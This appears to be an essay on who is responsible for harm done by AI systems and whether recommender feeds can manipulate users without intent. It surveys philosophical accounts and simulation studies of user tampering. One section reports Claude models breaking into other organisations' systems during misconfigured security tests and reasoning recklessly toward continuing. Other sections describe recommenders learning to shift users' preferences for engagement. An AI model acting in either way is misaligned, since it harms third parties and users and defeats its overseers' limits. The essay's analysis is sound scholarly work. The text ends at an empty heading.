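People often blame companies, even though companies, like AI systems, have no feelings or bodies. In 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. A crew member had failed to close the doors, but the official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit used the disaster to argue for holding companies responsible as well as individuals. If each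 person's fault is modest and the company's way of working made the disaster likely, blaming only individuals ignores the company's part in it.

On their account, an agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge the options, and can control which one it chooses. A company can meet these conditions through its boards, procedures and staff. List suggested in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that an AI system might one day meet them too. Until then, he argued, regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if some arrangement transfers liability to someone else.

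The comparison raises a problem for Sparrow, because a company cannot suffer, yet courts fine companies and most people regard the fines as punishment. Sparrow could reply that the fine hurts shareholders and managers, who can suffer. But that reply also shows where the comparison with AI fails. A ferry company includes people who can understand that passengers might drown and argue for a warning light on the bridge. The people who could understand what a feed does to the student are not part of the feed but work for the company that runs it, and on List's conditions that company is a much better candidate for responsibility than its software.

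### Two ways to hide

When the student's sister complains to the company behind the video app, it replies that the app is only a tool and that her brother chose what to watch. A few weeks later, the app removes a video she made, and when she asks why, an employee tells her that the algorithm decided. The company first treated the software as having no influence worth mentioning, then as the decision-maker. These positions are hard to reconcile, but each lets the company avoid explaining itself.

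Helen Nissenbaum described the "algorithm decided" excuse in 1996, well before social media feeds. Her *Accountability in a Computerized Society* lists four barriers to accountability: blaming the computer, the large number of people who work on any system, the habit of treating bugs as inevitable, and companies that own software while disclaiming liability for it. Bank clerks, ticket agents and students with late essays all blame the computer. Nissenbaum saw that this sounds plausible because the computer often does a job that a person used to do and is often part of the cause. But the computer's part in causing harm does not rule out human fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* adds that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to say who or what was responsible, which also makes the excuse hard to check.

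Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham call a deliberate or convenient version of this "agency laundering". They wrote in 2019 that people launder their agency when they hand a decision to a technology and let it shield them from having to answer for the results. One of their examples is Houston's school district, which rated teachers with a private company's secret algorithm and gave them no way to check their scores. Using the algorithm is not enough to count as laundering. The district must also cite it in place of a reason when a teacher asks why her rating fell.

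Laundering can look identical from outside to a responsibility gap, where nobody meets the conditions for blame, but in laundering somebody does meet them and has made that hard to see. When a company says there is a gap, we can find out whether it is real by asking what the company's staff knew and what they could have changed.

In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), a speech to AI researchers on 30 October, Pope Leo XIV warned that giving machines rights or legal personality could obscure human responsibility and leave injured people facing a faceless entity. He said machines are tools, not persons. TheWrap (2026) had reported in May that he wrote that AI systems do not "bear responsibility for consequences".

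Unlike what the company told the sister, Leo XIV's version of the tool view excuses nobody. In the same speech, he says the future of AI depends on people's choices, so they have a responsibility to guide, change and sometimes reject its uses. He also asks for independent oversight and remedies for harm.

He denies that machines are persons because they have no body, no experience, and no joy or pain. These reasons do less to settle the legal question, since a ferry company has none of these either and is a legal person. The argument about consequences is better. Legal personality for an AI system would help victims only if the system had money or insurance and victims could still bring claims against its makers. Otherwise, a company could assign its riskiest decisions to a separate "person" with no money. List's proposal to transfer liability avoids this by directing the victim's claim to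 somebody who can pay.

### Claude on the open internet

In 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, had to say publicly how far its models and its own staff were each at fault. Its assessment of 9 September covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Each test gave the model a fictional target and hidden information to find. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but the test environment, built by an outside partner, was misconfigured and left the internet open.

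In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the three incidents then known "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the fault lay more in how people had set up the tests than in how the models behaved. By September, after a closer look, Anthropic had concluded that the models' behaviour was also at fault. It described the models as reckless and said they interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. It also said that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

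When people call a driver reckless, they usually mean he knew about a danger and ignored it, and they blame him for that. Anthropic uses the word for a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when doing so could cause harm. A system could have that tendency without meeting any condition for blame.

The evidence about what the models "knew" is mixed. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When researchers reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the systems were real, it mostly behaved as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. Hints that nobody had authorised the attack made Opus 4.7 much less likely to go ahead. This shows some sensitivity to a morally relevant fact, but it is far from understanding why breaking in is wrong.

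If the misconfiguration is the main cause, the people who set up and supervised the tests are accountable for it. The July account says that Anthropic and its partner could both have reviewed the records more thoroughly, and that checking internet access beforehand would have helped. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence. It was also running the models without their usual security safeguards, as is standard in such tests. Taking more precautions would not have required anyone to predict exactly what Claude would do.

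Even if recklessness is the main cause, Anthropic may still be responsible, because it trained Claude. It had already reported milder forms of the behaviour in earlier models. It had also trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises meant to teach the model to accept failure when something legitimately blocked its task. Anthropic released the version without the exercises, which its employees found much more usable, although it did slightly worse on safety tests. The company now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake made on imperfect information. In a later simulation of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

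Matthias's argument partly applies here. Anthropic could not find a single root cause of the biased reasoning, and its tests before release had not revealed how serious the problem was. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for the full severity of the bias. But people chose the training, the test conditions and the amount of supervision, and they knew something about the risks of each.

In July, Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", in keeping with a "blameless postmortem culture". Engineers use blameless postmortems to get honest reports from colleagues who might otherwise fear punishment. This fits Tigard's point that people can explain and repair a failure without settling who deserves blame. It is less satisfying for the organisations whose systems the models entered, which had no part in that practice and may want to know whether someone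 was careless.

So far they have mostly had to take Anthropic's word for it. The company has signed an agreement for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate for an initial eight weeks. METR will have access to transcripts and employees, who may share confidential information with it.

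## Can a system manipulate people without intending to?

The student's sister might go further and say that the app manipulated her brother. The company could reply that nobody on its staff set out to exploit his anger and that the software has no intentions. This reply relies on step 4 of the argument from "no agency" to "no rules", that manipulating someone requires an intention. Step 4 is more plausible than the idea that only an agent can cause harm, since a flood can ruin a house but can't manipulate the owner.

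Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and from coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. They disagree about what it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three groups, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery or as pressure. Four cases show how much depends on the choice of account:

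- A con artist sells a widow shares in a gold mine that does not exist. He tells her that the offer closes at five, so that she has no time to ask her son.
- A mother sighs about her empty house whenever her daughter plans a trip. The daughter feels guilty and cancels. The mother believes she is only saying how she feels.
- The video feed keeps the student up until three with angry political videos.
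- A sunny day puts a man in such a good mood that he buys a jacket he can't afford.

The con artist clearly manipulates the widow, and the sun clearly doesn't manipulate the man. The mother and the feed are harder to judge.

### Accounts that require an aim

One example in Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) is a story about B. F. Skinner, the psychologist who studied how rewards shape behaviour. His students supposedly agreed to pay attention to him only when he stepped toward the door, and soon he was lecturing from the hallway.

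Noggle defined manipulative action as the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the decision. On this early version of his account, the manipulator has to regard the result as faulty. The con artist does, since he knows there is no mine. The mother does not, because she isn't trying to make her daughter feel more guilt than she should. The feed does not meet the condition either, because it has no view of what anyone ought to feel.

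On Noggle's account, manipulation requires an attempt. If each of Skinner's students had just happened to look up whenever he moved, with no plan, he would still have ended up in the hallway, but nobody would have manipulated him.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. By this definition, a person who invents a visit from their partner's mother to get the partner to clean the house is a manipulator. A cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level plausibly is too, although the benefit may justify it.

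This definition also excludes the mother, who isn't deliberately hiding anything. Susser and colleagues define online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence people covertly, so the manipulator is whoever uses the feed for that purpose. The managers might qualify as manipulators once they know that anger keeps people watching, but only if they mean to exploit it rather than just tolerate it.

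Michael Klenk objects that manipulation is often not hidden. His *(Online) Manipulation* describes Marianne, a moderate Republican who believes Twitter's algorithm favours posts that stir up emotion. She knows the radicals she follows are trying to provoke her, but she still becomes more resentful of the media and the left. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who openly play on guilt or temptation are usually trying, and failing, to hide their strategy. They would call such people manipulative, but would say these people have manipulated someone only if the target didn't notice.

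Klenk finds this odd because it means that a salesman who appeals to a car buyer's pride isn't manipulating him if the buyer sees through it. It could also encourage governments to educate users when they ought to regulate companies. Marianne's case is convincing because a trick can still work on someone who knows about it, as it may on the student who knows exactly what the feed is doing at two in the morning.

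### Manipulators who don't know it

In a 2003 paper, the American philosopher Marcia Baron treated manipulativeness as a vice, a tendency to go too far in influencing other people. The opposite vice is doing too little, as when a host says nothing and lets a drunk guest drive home. In later work, summarised in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023), she argued that manipulators need not be aware of any intent to manipulate, as long as they intend to get a result and are reckless about how they get it.

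The mother probably meets this condition. She wants her daughter to stay and pays no attention to how she brings that about. But if recklessness means ignoring a risk one has noticed, she was reckless only if she had some inkling that her sighs were unfair, which the feed cannot have had.

Kate Manne, an Australian philosopher, argued in a 2014 essay that people can manipulate others without realising it, because they often don't know their own motives. Her example is a woman who gives neglectful relatives lavish presents that make them feel guilty, although she doesn't recognise this as her purpose. On this view, a mother who sighs when her daughter plans a trip and cheers up when it is off is manipulating her daughter, even if she doesn't realise it. The evidence is the pattern of her behaviour.

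Manne's account still requires a motive, even if the manipulator can't see it. Most people would deny that a feed has motives. Yet the feed's behaviour also forms a pattern, since it shows angry videos while they keep the student watching and switches to something else when they stop working. Anyone who takes Dennett's intentional stance toward both the mother and the feed will find it hard to attribute a hidden motive only to the mother.

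### Indifference and selection

Klenk's own account concerns how the manipulator chooses a method. In its original form, it has two conditions:

1. The manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method.
2. The manipulator disregards whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

A parent who tricks a toddler into wearing a coat meets both conditions. The cold is a good reason to wear one, but the parent didn't choose the trick to make the child see that reason. Klenk accepts that this counts as manipulation. He uses the word neutrally and suspects that manipulating young children is often permissible.

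Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, calls the attitude in the second condition indifference. He had earlier called it carelessness, but that made manipulators sound lazy, and many of them plan with great care. He also replaces the manipulator's aim with a function, so no one has to intend the influence as long as it isn't an accident. YouTube's "watch next" list has the function of keeping people watching, and what it shows doesn't depend on whether a video gives the viewer any reason to watch it. On this account, the list is manipulative whatever its designers intended.

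Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson reach a similar conclusion in their chapter *Manipulative Machines*. They summarise it in Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) with an invented example. An engineer at Instagram builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest people, as measured by viewing time and clicks. The algorithm ends up showing Americans videos that call for insurrection, next to advertisements for guns. Some viewers are repelled but keep watching. The engineer does not foresee this, so it seems wrong to say that the engineer manipulated the viewers.

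Pepp and her colleagues show that defining manipulation only by its effect covers too much. Such a definition is the simplest way to call the algorithm itself manipulative, because it doesn't require intention. It counts any influence that bypasses people's rational decision-making and leads them to fall short of some ideal. For example, Daniel, who has been sober for three months, sees a stranger who looks like the former partner he used to drink with, and suddenly he wants to get drunk. The stranger hasn't manipulated Daniel, even though seeing the stranger's face bypassed his judgment.

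They therefore add the condition that the influence must be there partly because it tends to bypass people's judgment. This covers the algorithm, which keeps showing the videos because they get people to watch more than they would rationally choose to. It excludes the stranger's face, because Daniel's reaction isn't why the face looks the way it does.

### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

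Carroll and colleagues do not propose a definition of their own. They set out four dimensions along which definitions of manipulation by AI systems can differ:

- **Incentives.** A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises the score it receives in training. It may never act on the incentive.
- **Intent.** A system intends a behaviour if observers can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour will affect some objective.
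- **Covertness.** Influence is covert to the degree that people are unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- **Harm.** The influence leaves people worse off.

This use of "intent" implies nothing about consciousness or moral status, and Carroll and colleagues stress that it does not excuse designers. One of several tests for intent they discuss comes from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, who proposed in 2018 that, roughly, an agent intends an action if it performed the action, could have done something else, and expected no other option to be better. The feed easily meets these conditions, because it showed the student the angry video when it could have shown another, and no other video had a higher estimate.

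Under Henry Ashton's 2022 definition, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. By this test, the feed intends the student to keep watching. It doesn't intend him to be angry or tired, because it neither measures nor predicts his anger or his sleep. So even on a generous reading of intent, the feed has an aim, but that aim isn't to bypass his judgment. This is close to what Baron requires of a manipulator, except that the feed disregards the means without being aware of a risk.

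A third test is to change the effects of a system's actions and see whether it adapts. Engineers could run the feed on simulated users who find angry videos boring. If the feed switched to whatever held their attention, that would suggest it had been choosing angry videos for their effect. But a program can adapt by trial and error without planning, so passing the test is weak evidence of intent as Carroll and colleagues define it.

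There are other problems with measuring intent. Some tests require knowing what a system predicts and values, which is often hard to determine. Researchers don't agree on how much evidence is enough to show intent. A system may also represent the world so differently from humans that researchers wouldn't recognize its planning as an attempt to influence anybody.

They still hesitate to leave intent out of the definition. Suppose the feed occasionally picks a video almost at random to see how people respond, and one of these videos enrages the student and keeps him up. The feed never does it again. The influence was covert and harmful, and training rewards influence of that kind, but it seems too lax to call a single accident manipulation.

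Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. In their view, people who know about an influence are being persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. Marianne fits neither description, because she hasn't agreed to become more resentful and nobody has restricted her options. Covertness is also hard to define for software, because a person may know that an algorithm picks the videos without knowing what it maximises.

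Choosing a baseline for measuring harm can be political. If people would have drifted to the left or right without the feed, someone has to decide whether preventing that drift harmed them. Some researchers avoid the problem by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, but this leads to the absurd conclusion that software manipulates pupils when it orders maths exercises to help them learn faster.

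### The four cases compared

The table shows whether the person or thing in each case manipulates anyone. It leaves open whether the company behind the feed does.

| Account | Con artist | Unaware mother | Watch-time feed | Sunny day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noggle (1996): trying to make someone fall short of ideals | Yes | No | No | No |
| Susser and colleagues: intentional hidden influence | Yes | No | No | No |
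| Baron: an aim, with recklessness about the means | Yes | Probably | No, unless recklessness needs no awareness | No |
| Manne: a motive that may be hidden from its owner | Yes | Yes | No, unless feeds have motives | No |
| Effect alone: influence that bypasses judgment | Yes | Yes, if the guilt is excessive | Yes | Yes |
| Klenk: purposeful influence, indifferent to revealing reasons | Yes | Yes, if she sighs because it works | Yes | No |
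| Pepp and colleagues: influence that is there because it bypasses judgment | Yes | Yes, if the habit lasts because guilt works | Yes, for some videos | No |
| Carroll and colleagues: four dimensions, no single verdict | High on all four | Incentive clear, the rest arguable | Incentive clear, intent and covertness partial, harm likely | No incentive or intent |

Recent philosophers are divided in much the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry revised in March 2026, Massimo Renzo argued in 2025 that manipulation requires intentionally interfering with people's efforts to respond to their reasons. Noggle's 2025 theory describes manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. That definition alone would count the sunny day as manipulation if the decision about the jacket was a mistake, so it needs a further condition on who or what does the influencing.

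Shlomo Cohen, also writing in 2025, denies that manipulation has necessary and sufficient conditions. He thinks an influence is more manipulative the more closely it resembles operating a person like a machine. Intending to treat someone that way is one relevant feature, along with exploiting psychological weaknesses, lacking transparency and having unwanted effects. The feed has several of these features and the sun has very few, so on Cohen's view the feed can be fairly manipulative without intending anything. But he also argues that manipulation isn't typically bad, since people use mild forms of it to put each other at ease.

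Some computer scientists already use a working definition of manipulation that doesn't mention intent. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper about warning people when a chatbot may be manipulating them, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user toward an objective that is hidden from the user. This definition is convenient for experiments, but a company could avoid meeting it by announcing that its feed maximises watch time, even though the feed would still keep a student up just as late.

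### Sunshine and shop lights

The main objection to dropping intent is that manipulation would then include any influence at all. As the table shows, this is a serious problem for definitions based only on effects. Klenk and Pepp's group reply that a feed, unlike the weather, influences people the way it does because of the effect this has on them.

To test this reply, suppose a shopping centre installs software that adjusts the lighting from hour to hour and keeps whatever settings make people spend more. It settles on light much like that of a sunny afternoon. The man walks in, cheers up and buys the same jacket. Nobody told the software to change anyone's mood. The light affects him exactly as the sun did, but it has that colour and brightness because shoppers spend more under it, whereas the sun's brightness doesn't depend on what shoppers do. If customers grew used to the light and stopped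 spending, the software would try other settings.

This difference between the lights and the sun doesn't depend on anybody's intentions. On Pepp and her colleagues' account, the video that the feed picked at random wasn't manipulation, because the feed didn't choose it for its effect on anyone. Carroll and colleagues wanted a condition about intent partly to exclude such accidents, but a condition about selection also excludes them, without requiring anyone to find a plan inside the software.

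The feed bases its estimates for the student partly on other people's behaviour, especially on his first evening, so it doesn't select every video for its effect on him in particular. This hardly matters, because a con artist also practises on earlier victims, and the widow he deceives still has a complaint against him.

However, selecting something for its effect isn't enough to make it manipulation. The maths software selects exercises for their effect on pupils, but it helps them to reason. The influence must also bypass judgment, and philosophers have no precise account of what that means. Graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking may work on people's feelings without telling them anything new, and people dress up for job interviews to make an impression that one outfit can't justify. Neither is obviously manipulation. Requiring intent wouldn't exclude them, because both are intentional,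 so this vagueness is a problem for any definition of manipulation.

A harder problem is that the feed's score rises with watch time no matter how the feed gets it, so a documentary that the student is glad to have seen also raises the score. On Pepp and her colleagues' account, the feed manipulates him with a video only if the video is there partly because it gets him to watch more than he would rationally choose to. One way to check is to imagine that he watched only what he would choose on reflection and ask whether the video would still be near the top of his feed. The documentary probably would be, but the angriest video at two in the morning probably wouldn't.

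On Klenk's account, every recommendation from a feed that selects for watch time is manipulative, even a cookery video for someone who wants to learn to cook, since the feed never picks a video because it reveals reasons to the viewer. Klenk also accepts that a politician manipulates voters if she gives them sound arguments only because she thinks this will win her the election, an example he takes from Moti Gorin. That is hard to believe. She may be cynical, but voters who weigh her arguments and find them good have little to complain about. Klenk concedes that avoiding an overly broad category remains a key challenge, at least for systems that generate text and images. The condition that Pepp and her colleagues add does more to meet that challenge.

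### Is the dispute only about a word?

Whether the sister and the company call it manipulation doesn't change how much sleep her brother lost. They could stop using the word and still agree that the feed ranked videos by expected watch time, that anger kept him awake and that nobody planned it.

One can even describe the damage to his judgment without mentioning a manipulator. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2025) uses the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between wanting something and wanting to want it, which is a second-order desire. Someone who keeps scrolling because he wants to, but wishes he didn't want to, isn't acting on the desires he endorses. Brown argues that feeds frustrate second-order desires because they rely on signals, such as clicks, that reveal little about what people want to want.

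Anne Barnhill argues that, for many purposes in applied ethics, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying the feature of an influence that bothers people and asking whether it is really a problem. In Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), Klenk replies that a general label saves people from having to judge every misleading website and targeted advertisement from scratch. The label does this only if people draw the same conclusions from it. If the sister means that the feed got around her brother's judgment and the company hears an accusation of malice, the label makes their dispute worse.

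But part of the dispute is about who has wronged whom. *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola, 2023) distinguishes a person's capacity to act autonomously from the right to be treated as autonomous. A misleading website violates the right even if an experienced user sees through it and chooses as well as ever, and fake news can prevent people from making an informed decision without taking the right away. The student's capacity suffers equally whether or not anyone meant to exploit him. But knowing that the feed has no intentions isn't enough to decide whether someone has violated his right, because that depends on what the people at the company knew and how they treated him.

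In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk distinguishes manipulated behaviour from manipulative behaviour. He argues that an injustice explains manipulated behaviour and that the injustice need not involve anyone's intentions, so a mere tool can manipulate people. On this view, the sister could say, without accusing anyone of plotting against her brother, that the app manipulated him. She would still have to show that he was treated unjustly.

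The company's defence was that the student chose what to watch. Many philosophers think manipulation can invalidate a person's consent, but whether it does seems to depend less on the manipulator's intention than on the state of the person who consents. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% survive it than that 10% die. A surgeon who has never heard of this effect could sway a patient by accident as much as another surgeon could on purpose. The surgeon who does it on purpose is more to blame, but the two patients understand their decision equally well. Likewise, the feed's lack of intent doesn't show that the student's choices reflected his own judgment.

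Laws that refer to manipulation, such as the European Union's ban on certain manipulative AI systems, need some definition of it. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who proposed a legal right against manipulation in 2025, doubts that anyone can define the everyday concept precisely. But he thinks an approximate definition is enough if it identifies the forms that governments should regulate.

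For the feed, the most useful evidence would be what the student would have chosen on reflection. Carroll and colleagues suggest that platforms ask people how much time they would like to spend on the app next month, and later whether they approve of how they have changed. If he asks for half an hour a day and the feed keeps him for three hours with videos he wishes he hadn't watched, the sister has a good case. The company is best placed to ask him, but it earns money from the extra time he spends watching.

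## How can training for engagement produce manipulation that nobody planned?

The company behind the video app may be telling the truth when it says that nobody set out to exploit the student's anger. Its engineers may have trained the software only to raise watch time. That goal could still produce a feed that exploits his anger, depending on how the software learns and how far into the future its training counts watch time.

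### Predict, rank, observe, update

The feed ranks videos by the student's estimated watch time, then corrects its estimates using how long he actually watches. If he watches a video for eight minutes when the estimate was six, the software adjusts its internal numbers so that the estimate would have been slightly closer, perhaps 6.2 minutes. The same numbers are used for every user, so the estimates for similar videos and similar people rise too. If angry videos keep people like him watching, the software raises its estimates for those videos without needing a label for anger.

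A feed's choices can change the person whose behaviour it predicts, whereas a weather forecaster, who also predicts, observes and updates, doesn't change the weather by forecasting it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out that this gives a recommender two ways to become more accurate. It can make better predictions about its users, or it can make them easier to predict. The paper calls a system's effect on its own future data "auto-induced distributional shift". Such a shift can be harmless or even the system's whole purpose, as when a collision alarm makes a driver brake and so prevents the crash it predicted.

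### Two minutes now, ten minutes later

Suppose a user with moderate tastes watches a calm video for 10 minutes and an angry one for 8. Each angry video also has a 20% chance of hooking him permanently, after which he watches every angry video for 20 minutes.

A ranker that maximises the response to the next video compares 10 with 8 and shows the calm one. A ranker that maximises total watch time has to put a value on later minutes, and engineers usually do this with a discount factor between 0 and 1. At 0.9, a minute on the next video counts as 0.9 of a minute now, a minute on the one after counts as 0.81, and so on. This is equivalent to assuming that the user has a 10% chance of leaving for good after each video.

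Let C be the value of always showing calm videos. It equals 10 minutes now plus 0.9 times the same value again:

C = 10 + 0.9C, so C = 100 minutes

Let H be the value of showing angry videos to a user who is already hooked:

H = 20 + 0.9H, so H = 200 minutes

Let A be the value of always showing angry videos to a user who isn't hooked yet. The first video brings 8 minutes. After it, there is a 20% chance that he is hooked and an 80% chance that he is back where he started:

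A = 8 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 200 + 0.8A) = 44 + 0.72A, so A ≈ 157 minutes

The far-sighted ranker therefore shows angry videos, even though each one loses two minutes with a user who isn't hooked.

Angry videos are better for the ranker than calm ones only when the discount factor, d, is above 0.5. Replacing one calm video with an angry one loses 2 minutes now but has a 0.2 probability of adding 10 minutes to every later video. Together, the later videos count as much as d + d² + d³ + … = d/(1 − d) videos now. The expected gain is therefore 0.2 × 10 × d/(1 − d), or 2d/(1 − d), which equals the 2-minute loss when d = 0.5. At that point, both policies are worth 20 minutes.

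No one gave the system the goal of hooking the user. The engineers chose minutes as the score and 0.9 as the discount factor, perhaps because they wanted people to keep coming back and not just fall for clickbait. They did not choose the 20% chance, which is a fact about the user.

The software can learn this by trial and error. In a common method called Q-learning, it estimates the value of each choice in each situation. After every video, it moves the estimate toward the minutes it just recorded plus the discounted value of the situation that followed. Once it has recorded some hooked users watching for 20 minutes at a time, it assigns a high value to having a hooked user, which raises its estimate for the angry videos that came before. It needs some sign that a user has changed, which his recent viewing history provides.

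The result depends heavily on the invented numbers. If each angry video had a 2% chance of hooking the user, the expected gain at a discount factor of 0.9 would be 1.8 minutes. That is less than the 2 minutes lost by showing the video, so the far-sighted ranker would show only calm videos.

The short-sighted ranker isn't safe either. Feeds have to experiment to learn, so suppose it shows an angry video in one slot out of twenty, at random. Each video then has a 1% chance of hooking the user, and after 100 videos the ranker has hooked about 63% of users. From then on it shows them angry videos, because that yields 20 minutes rather than 10. The far-sighted ranker hooks 89% of users within ten videos. Both rankers change people, but only the far-sighted one chooses angry videos because they will change people, which matters under some definitions of manipulation.

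### Simulated users who changed

Krueger and colleagues found that keeping a system short-sighted, an obvious precaution, can fail. In one of their tests, a program repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate. If it does, it loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. A program trained only on the current round's score should never cooperate, and simple learners almost never did.

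The researchers then added an outer loop, which trained many copies of the program at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Cooperation often became common. Each copy's training still counted only the current round, but copies that tended to cooperate collected points from their earlier cooperation, so they scored well and the outer loop kept them.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender. Showing a user an article raised their interest in its topic, and users came back more or less often depending on how much the top article interested them. With the outer loop, the recommender became accurate sooner, and both the users' interests and the make-up of the audience changed faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user. The researchers had built these shifts into the simulation, so the experiment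 showed only that the outer loop made them larger, and only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Moving the copies between groups of users, so that none benefited from changes it had caused, worked in the simple tests but not in the news recommender.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) studied a system trained from the start to maximise clicks over time. It made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others. They assumed that right-wing articles would make left-wing users keener on left-wing ones, and that left-wing articles would make right-wing users keener on right-wing ones. They based this on research in which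 seeing opposing views made social media users more polarised.

Q-learning found a three-phase strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the session, the system tested a left-wing user's tastes. In the second quarter, it showed him mostly right-wing articles, which he rarely clicked on but which made him more partisan. In the second half, it showed him left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrists, whom its recommendations could not polarise, what they already liked.

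Kasirzadeh and Evans call this "user tampering". Under their test, a system exploits tampering if it would have learned to recommend something different had its recommendations not affected users' later preferences. The far-sighted ranker in the worked example meets this condition. Without the 20% chance, always showing angry videos would be worth 80 minutes, so the ranker would choose calm ones.

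A cruder policy, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stayed with whichever source had done best, earned about as many clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans found it worrying that repeated training still produced tampering when a safer policy was nearly as good. The result also suggests that a platform might lose little by giving up tampering.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue that a recommender can gain engagement by changing people's preferences, because some preferences are easier to satisfy. More content may suit them, or they may be stronger and so produce more engagement. Their simulated users could drift toward tastes that made their choices more predictable. A far-sighted recommender pushed most users to one such set of tastes and scored 7.49 for total engagement,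 while a short-sighted one moved them less and scored 5.71. When the researchers rescored the same recommendations by the preferences users had at the start, the far-sighted recommender got −0.08 and the short-sighted one 1.99.

Carroll and colleagues also trained a far-sighted recommender to score well on two further standards: users' initial preferences and the preferences they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. Its score on initial preferences rose to 6.21, but its engagement fell by about 30%, to 5.28, which is lower than even the short-sighted recommender's. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that earns money from engagement would notice it. Staying close to users' initial preferences is also not always good for them, since people often want to develop new interests.

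All three groups of researchers wrote the rules for how their simulated users changed, and Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which the system would act on its incentive. The simulations therefore show that ordinary training methods can find and use a way of changing people if one exists. They can't show how often real people change in these ways, or whether the gain from changing them would be large enough to matter, which is the difference between 20% and 2% in the worked example.

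### Crisps and salad

A feed can also serve people badly without changing them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and kindly refills it, wrongly concluding that the guest wants more. Refilling the bowl would have been right if it had held salad, but the guest was hoping the host would take the crisps away.

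In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a considered self. After each video there is a probability p that the impulsive self wants another, in which case the user watches it without stopping to decide. Otherwise the considered self decides. It gets an average value of v from each video until it has had enough, and after each video there is a probability q that it still wants more. Spending the time on something else would be worth W per video. This gives two formulas:

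average number of videos per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first part covers the videos he wants, and the second covers those he watches only because his impulsive self kept going. If he expects a visit to be worth less than nothing, he stays away. Here is what happens when v = 1.5 and W = 1:

| Feed | p | q | Videos per visit | Value to the user |
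|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Harder still | 0.714 | 0.8 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Slightly harder than that | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0, because he quits | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.867 | 7.5 | 3.75 |

A platform that sees only the number of videos watched can't tell the third row from the last. In both, visits have grown from 5 videos to 7.5, but in one the user gets nothing out of them and in the other he gets more than ever. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can vary only how hard it is to stop, the setting that maximises engagement always gives the user zero value. If stopping gets any harder, he goes "cold turkey", which a platform that took rising engagement as a sign of happiness would not expect. If the videos also get more enjoyable as they get harder to put down, engagement and value rise together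 for a while before they diverge.

This platform considers only the current visit, and its only aim is to make users happy. So training only for the short term would not solve the problem, and neither would good intentions. The platform would need other evidence of what people value.

The model is a proof about an idealised user, who can foresee how much a visit will be worth. It also treats the considered self's preferences as the real ones, though some people would say an evening of silly videos was exactly what they wanted. But it requires weaker assumptions than the simulations do, since it needs only that people sometimes keep watching when they would rather stop.

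### Two users in a hundred

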